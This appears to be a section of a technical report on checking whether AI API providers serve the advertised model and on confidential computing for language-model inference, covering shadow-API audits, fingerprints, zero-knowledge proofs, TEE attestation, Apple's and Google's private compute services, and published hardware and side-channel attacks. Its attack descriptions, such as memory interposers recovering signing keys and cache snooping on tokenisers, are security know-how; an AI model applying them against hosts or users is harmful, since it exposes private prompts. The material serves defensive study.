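Newer tests address some of these problems. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. This works better than averaging across answers when a provider substitutes only some of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that text alone can reveal compression, but only for some questions and models.

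Log probabilities are more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeatedly requesting one token can detect a single step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. This method can show that a model has changed, but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

### What audits of commercial services found

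*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found many discrepancies in "shadow APIs", services that resell access to other companies' models, such as GPT-5, without documenting where they get it. It found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services.

They then tested eight models from each of three sellers. Their main tool sends each service a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 combinations, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two sellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In a controlled test, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so random errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

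But not all 11 look like attempts to save money. In four cases, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply that. The largest drop in quality occurred where the tool identified the model as the advertised one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three sellers. It is unclear from the study whether the tool missed a substitution or something else was wrong.

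Customers may also pay for more computing than they expect. In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), the official service counted 36 input tokens for one request, while three resellers reported more than 4,400. At the six resellers where the audit could check account balances, including one of these three, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. The resellers may have added long hidden instructions to the request, but the audit did not establish the cause. Overcharging for a model's hidden reasoning is even harder to detect, because the customer never sees those tokens.

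The developer of an open model can publish reference results for comparison. On some hosts of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the use of software tools was only 61–72% similar to the original's. Moonshot later released a free testing tool, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Such tests can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports spending a total of $7.20 to audit 104 services offering 14 open models.

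### Recomputing an answer

A customer with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the calculation and compare results, but two honest runs may not match exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. On GPUs, the order depends on the hardware and workload. One study ran the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different replies.

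*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a reply token by token instead of comparing whole replies. The checker feeds the provider's finished reply into a trusted copy of the model and sees which token the copy would choose at each position. One early difference therefore doesn't affect every later comparison. Processing a finished reply is also often three to five times faster than generating one.

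The provider and the checker also use the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices. In many inference servers, the model gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random number, and the highest total wins:

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| "dog" | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

The expected token is "dog". If the provider returned "cat", the gap is 0.2, which could be a rounding difference. Many larger gaps would suggest a different model or different settings. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. 300 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit compression almost perfectly, but identifying smaller changes took thousands of tokens.

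Few services let customers use a shared seed in this way. Customers can instead turn off the randomness, but a dishonest provider could use the correct model only for requests with randomness off.

Karvonen and colleagues used this simpler version to test five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with their advertised precision. The results for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their difference. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove fraud, though it is a reason to ask the provider questions.

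### Fingerprints of intermediate results

A provider can make checking faster by sending a fingerprint, a short summary of the model's intermediate results. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B produces lists of 4,096 numbers. The provider and the checker use the same randomly chosen formula to combine one of these lists into, say, eight numbers. Similar lists give similar fingerprints, so the checker can accept small differences caused by rounding and reject larger ones. An ordinary checksum would not work, because even a tiny rounding difference would change it completely.

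In the *DiFR* experiments, fingerprints from just two tokens could reveal 4-bit compression. Compressing the stored results of earlier tokens is a subtler change. Near-perfect detection of it took less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same type of GPU, and up to 30 bytes per token when they used different types.

A fingerprint shows that someone ran the reply through the right model, but not that this model wrote it. A provider could generate text with a cheap model and then run it through the genuine one to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this extra step removes the savings. It would remove most of them, but a provider with a very cheap substitute might still save something, because a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text.

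### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation and fingerprints both require the checker to have the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't need the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove mathematically that those weights produced a particular result.

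Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. For example, multiplying two tables of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. You can check a claimed product by multiplying it and the original pair by the same random list of numbers, then comparing the results. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems use related techniques, along with cryptography that hides the weights.

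Creating the proof takes the most computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Karvonen and colleagues report how long this takes for two systems, zkLLM and ZKTorch. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) also tests a third, DeepProve, on a processor without a GPU.

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
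| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One run of the model | 803 seconds |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion weights | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |

By comparison, Cai and colleagues generated 117 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU. Checking the zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-weight model took 2.36 seconds, so the provider does almost all the work. These proof systems also usually require whole-number arithmetic, for which current GPUs are poorly suited.

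Proof systems are improving fairly quickly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for verifying training. With a 13-billion-weight model, it can prove its part of the calculation for 512 tokens in 131 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proposes proving each layer separately so that many machines can work at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The largest open models have hundreds of billions of weights, so proving every answer is still unrealistic.

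A faster option is to prove only part of each calculation. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a small selection for checking. The customer can check this selection in about 12 milliseconds, but has to download 3.4 MB instead of zkLLM's 183 kB. Someone who falsifies only a small part of the calculation may also go undetected in a single check.

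### How many answers to check

Checking a random sample makes even expensive methods affordable. Suppose a provider falsifies 1% of its answers and a customer checks 300 at random with a test that never misses a false one. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of finding at least one false answer is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

The number of checks depends on the share of false answers, not on the total number of answers:

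| Share of answers falsified | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An imperfect test needs a larger sample. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that detects only 1% of the false answers. About 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the provider, as long as the test never flags an honest answer. In the paper's prototype, based on vLLM, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answer. Auditing this way reduced the server's capacity by about 1%.

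The provider must not be able to tell which requests the auditor will check, or it could answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. Even then, random checks work only against frequent cheating. A provider that uses a cheaper model to save money has to do so often, but one that wants to mislead a particular customer may need only one false answer. If one answer in a million is false, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. A customer who depends on a particular answer should have that answer recomputed. Hardware attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, can cover every request, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker.

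None of these checks on inference would detect a backdoor inserted during training. If the weights contain one, an honest provider will calculate the attacker's chosen answer. Recomputing with the same weights will give the same result, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm it.

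## Can data be processed remotely without the host being able to read it?

Data can largely be processed remotely without the host being able to read it, provided that the chips work as designed and nobody tampers with the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate a program, so the host can run it without being able to read its data. Chip makers call this confidential computing, and it slows recent GPUs only slightly. Cryptographic methods can hide data without relying on the chips, but they are still much too slow for large language models.

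### One confidential request, step by step

The host first starts a confidential virtual machine, using a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU creates a temporary key for each virtual machine, encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, but if it reads that memory, it gets only encrypted bytes.

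The GPU needs readable numbers too, so the protection has to extend to it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how Nvidia does this on the H100. Nvidia leaves much of the design undocumented, so the researchers intercepted traffic between its drivers and the GPU and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

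A prompt travels to the GPU through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the prompt before putting it there, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control settings. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million locations from the host's side. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what all of those 1,042 locations contain.

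None of this helps a customer who connects to an ordinary server set up to look like a protected one. Attestation is meant to prevent that. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report containing hashes, short codes calculated from their firmware and software. If the approved hash for a program is 7A3F and the report contains 7A40, the program has changed and the customer's device sends no data. (Real hashes are much longer.) The GPU's signing key derives partly from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip, and a chain of Nvidia certificates confirms that the chip is genuine.

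Once the reports pass, the customer's device encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. A company can protect its weights in a similar way by storing the model encrypted and releasing the key only after a successful check. The model then runs as usual, and the answer goes back encrypted.

The last step is deleting the data, and the GPU can wipe freed memory. On a reset, it also deletes its keys and clears the protected region before the host can see its contents. But the hardware doesn't stop a program inside the virtual machine from saving prompts to a log and sending the log elsewhere. Attestation identifies the program, though someone still has to examine what it does.

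The customer therefore continues to rely on several parties:

| Party | What the customer relies on it for |
|---|---|
| CPU and GPU makers | Sound chips and firmware, and keeping the signing keys secret |
| Author of the software inside | Deleting prompts, and leaving no exploitable bugs |
| Whoever approves the hashes | Approving only software that someone has examined |
| Anyone who can touch the machine | Not attaching hardware to it |

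The host can also switch the service off at any time, since confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability. The host can see the sizes and times of messages to the customer, and some internal traffic too. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia encrypted the contents of commands to the GPU but left most of the labels attached to them readable. A hostile host could change some of these labels to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers reported this to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels too.

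### What the protection costs

On Nvidia's H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% in throughput, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. The most detailed figures are for the B200, from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*:

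| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, with tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, with tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with SGLang as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed, but communication is slower because the CPU has to encrypt every instruction that starts a kernel. This raises the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A test program that started 181 kernels per step took 2,644 microseconds per step without protection and 6,358 with it. Recording the whole step in advance, so that the CPU could start it with one instruction, reduced the times to 2,500 without protection and 2,589 with it. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it.

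Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low slowdown figures. But they changed only the protection settings between the two runs in each pair, and they published the bad results along with the good ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so an operator may also need some spare capacity. Even so, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential inference, unless the operator can't tune the software.

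### Apple's service and Google's

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original version, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. A device encrypts each request only for a small group of servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's staff have no ordinary way to look at a request. Each server deletes the data after replying and changes its disk encryption keys at every restart.

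Apple also assumes an attacker might physically take over a few servers. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the part of the system that picks the servers receives no information identifying the user. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each device encrypts its request for 10 of them. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1% of requests, but could not choose whose.

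In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, with Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data need attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple says it also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, name Google's Titan security chip as one of these roots of trust and add that the host software is open source. The service started as a preview, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's.

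Google has a comparable service of its own, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for users' devices:

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sending data | The device compares attested software with a public log | The device verifies that the software is authentic and unaltered |
| Data kept after the reply | None | None so far, but Google plans an encrypted memory |
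| What outsiders can inspect | The public log, every production software image, some source code and a test version that runs on a Mac | A technical brief, a public record of the server software and the results of an independent audit |

Private AI Compute's planned memory would let Google's assistant continue a conversation on another device. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that only the user's devices would hold the keys, and that the server would decrypt the memory briefly for each request. The service would still be a larger target than one that stores nothing, because a flaw in the server could expose months of conversations instead of one request.

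Apple's approach lets outsiders check more than an audit does, because anyone can search a published software image for flaws, whereas an audit records only what one team found at one time. Using Apple's test version, a researcher at the security company Sentry found a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, in the program that sets up each server as it starts (*Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026). The program unpacked archives without checking whether the file names inside pointed outside the intended folder. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could therefore write files anywhere with full administrative rights. The researcher used this to redirect records of the server's activity to his own machine, and Apple paid him $150,000.

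The flaw was in genuine Apple software. Attestation can prove that a server runs the exact program Apple published, but not that the program is safe.

### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

Two attacks published in 2025 defeated memory encryption with cheap hardware. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
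| Memory type | DDR5 | DDR4 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 |
| Access needed | Physical access and control of the operating system | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| How it works | Records encrypted memory traffic | Redirects protected addresses to other locations |
| Technologies broken | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to the design choice to encrypt memory deterministically in server CPUs, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and these encrypt to 9C and 41. Someone who records 9C, 41, 9C knows that the first and third values are equal, and can work out all three after learning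 any one of them.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such repetitions to recover a signing key. The signing calculation looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a few digits of the secret key. By matching the encrypted value being read with the encrypted table entries, they could work out those digits. Earlier researchers had put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

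Stealing the key is more serious than reading any single prompt, because Intel's whole attestation system depends on keys like it. With the key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any machine, including one with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model interface that passed every check. A customer's device would have encrypted its prompt correctly and sent it to a server whose owner could read everything.

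Battering RAM tampers with memory instead of recording it. The device behaves normally at first, so it passes the checks at startup, and then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). After that, it can make the CPU read old or altered data. KU Leuven, the team's Belgian university, notes that Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier attack of this kind with software, but that the hardware was still exposed.

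Both manufacturers regard these attacks as outside their threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plan for a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing CPUs with an update. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with up to 1 TB on servers, and Intel has discontinued it.

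The manufacturers' documents have excluded physical attacks for years. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't trust the host, which has the easiest physical access. Sellers of the technology are sometimes unclear about this exclusion. Asad and Grunseid, for example, include someone with physical access among the people it keeps out.

How much this matters depends on who hosts the server. At a large cloud company, an employee would have to fit a device to a particular server without anyone noticing. A small or anonymous host could do it at leisure. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular CPUs known to be in one. Apple's ledger of machines serves a similar purpose. All of these measures reintroduce some need to trust the operator.

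### The attacks of 2026 needed no hardware

The most relevant new attack for AI users runs entirely in the host's software. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX without decrypting any memory. They watched the tokeniser, the program that turns words into numbered tokens by looking them up in a table. The host can't read the table entries, but the CPU's caches reveal which 64-byte pieces of memory the program has just used. Because the table's layout is public, each sequence of accesses points to a particular token.

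All three generations of Intel server CPUs that the researchers tested were vulnerable. Protecting the GPU does not prevent the leak, which occurs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. The researchers notified Intel and major AI companies in November 2025.

Intel also excludes this kind of side channel from its threat model. In *TDXRay*, AMD took the same view of its own products and advised developers to write programs whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. The researchers built a tokeniser on that principle for Llama 3.2, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. It accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the prompt is, and it added little time compared with running the model. This is a good fix, but every service has to adopt it separately.

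Two other attacks broke AMD's isolation itself. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changed how data travels inside the processor, which misled AMD's security coprocessor during setup. A hostile host could then read and write all of a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used a related method to make the coprocessor write values the attacker chose.

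AMD treated *FABRICKED* as a real vulnerability. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists corrected firmware for its EPYC 9005 server processors from November 26, 2025, and gives the minimum version that customers should require. Attacks like this are less worrying in the long run than TEE.fail because an update can stop them, but they show that keeping a hostile host out depends on complicated firmware that researchers are still finding ways to bypass.

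### A protected program can still have memory errors

Attackers can still exploit a memory error in a program that is isolated from the host. Suppose a company runs a vulnerable version of vLLM in a confidential virtual machine, and a customer sends a sparse tensor with a false position. The encrypted connection delivers the tensor intact, and PyTorch writes outside its buffer as it would anywhere else. The CPU decrypts memory for whatever program runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who takes over that program can read other customers' prompts. A leak like Bleeding Llama would also work, because the server itself sends the data out.

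Attestation helps a little, because a customer's device can refuse a version with a known flaw. But confidential mode can make unknown attacks harder to investigate. Nvidia disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in this mode so the measurements can't leak data, and a host that can't look inside the virtual machine can't easily tell that someone has broken in.

Gu and colleagues also point out that the virtual machine has full control over its GPU, so a compromise of one undermines the other. An attacker inside the virtual machine could try attacks on the GPU, such as the code injection described earlier.

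The parts of Apple's software that receive and distribute requests are written in Swift, a memory-safe language, and a separate process handles the first stage of each request. Apple also restarts shared processes regularly, which limits how long an intruder or leftover data can remain. On Google's machines, a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the keys.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

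Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return a result that only the customer can decrypt. In a simplified version, the customer picks a secret number, such as 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the customer adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001 to it. To decrypt a result, the customer divides it by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

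| | Calculation | Encrypted value | Remainder | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 2 | 2 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 | 7,029 | 22 | 2 |
| The digit 3 | 3 + 10 + 5 × 1,001 | 5,018 | 13 | 3 |
| Sum | 7,029 + 5,018 | 12,047 | 35 | 5 |
| Product | 7,029 × 5,018 | 35,271,522 | 286 | 6 |

The server can calculate the last two encrypted values without knowing the secret number or either digit. But the remainders grow, especially with multiplication. If the server multiplied the product by an encrypted 1 with a remainder of 11, the new remainder would be 3,146. That is more than 1,001, so it would wrap round to 143, and the customer would get 3 instead of 6. Real schemes use very large numbers and periodically have to refresh the encrypted values, which is slow. A language model needs billions of multiplications per token, and operations such as exponentials, which the server can only approximate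 with sums and products.

Secure multi-party computation splits the data between servers instead. Suppose a customer wants to add 5 and 9 without showing either number to anyone. All the sums below keep only the last two digits:

| | Server A | Server B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 5 | 63 | 42 | 105, so 05 |
| Shares of 9 | 28 | 81 | 109, so 09 |
| Each server adds its shares | 91 | 23 | 114, so 14 |

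The customer chose 63 and 28 at random, so neither server's own shares reveal anything about the secret numbers. Addition is fast because the servers don't have to communicate. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because part of the product combines A's share of one number with B's share of the other, and neither server has both. The servers therefore have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications. They must also belong to parties that won't cooperate against the customer, since together they could recover the secret numbers by adding the shares.

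Both methods are far from ordinary use, judging by published times. PUMA, a three-server system presented in 2023, needed about five minutes to generate one token with a Llama model of 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take nearly 17 hours. NEXUS, a 2024 system based on homomorphic encryption, took 37 seconds and 164 MB of traffic to process one short text with BERT, a model with only about 0.1 billion weights. BOLT, an earlier system, needed about 60 GB for the same task.

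That improvement in traffic suggests that these figures will soon be out of date, so they are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the best current performance. But PUMA would have to become 3,000 times faster to produce ten tokens per second, whereas a confidential GPU loses a few percent of its speed. For now, homomorphic encryption suits much smaller tasks. Apple, for example, uses it to match landmarks in users' photos against a database on its servers.

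Both methods hide the data, but the fastest versions generally assume that the servers follow the agreed steps. Checking that they did requires a separate safeguard, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

### Keeping some of the work on the device

The simplest way to hide a prompt from a host is to process it on the user's device. Apple argues that on-device processing is safer because users control their devices, researchers can inspect them, and there is no central store of everyone's data for an attacker to target. Memory limits which models can run on a device. A good phone can hold the 4 GB of a compressed model with 8 billion weights, but not the 35 GB of one with 70 billion. Many services therefore use a small local model for easy requests and send the rest to a server.

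Split processing instead divides a single model between the user's device and the server. The device runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate values to the server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the text itself, but these values can reveal it.

Suppose the device only looks up each token in the model's table of learned values, where "flu" is (0.2, 0.7) and "HIV" is (0.9, 0.1). A host that has the same table and receives (0.9, 0.1) can tell that the word is "HIV". Running more layers on the device mixes each word with earlier ones, but usually not with later ones. If the host has a copy of those layers, it can try every possible first token, keep the one that produces the numbers it received, and move on to the second. With 128,000 possible tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.56 million attempts, which one GPU can easily make.

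The device could add random noise to the numbers, but enough noise to hide the text from the host also makes the model's answers worse. Keeping the first layers secret would rule out this direct comparison, but a host might still train another model to reverse them. In a 2023 experiment, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from embeddings, each of which summarises a whole text as a single list of numbers. Split processing usually sends one list for every token, which gives an attacker more information.

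It also sends far more data than the text itself. With 4,096 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, a 10,000-token document becomes about 82 MB. To hide the answer, the device also has to run the last layers, because a host that runs them can read each token as the model produces it. The provider would then have to give every user part of its weights.
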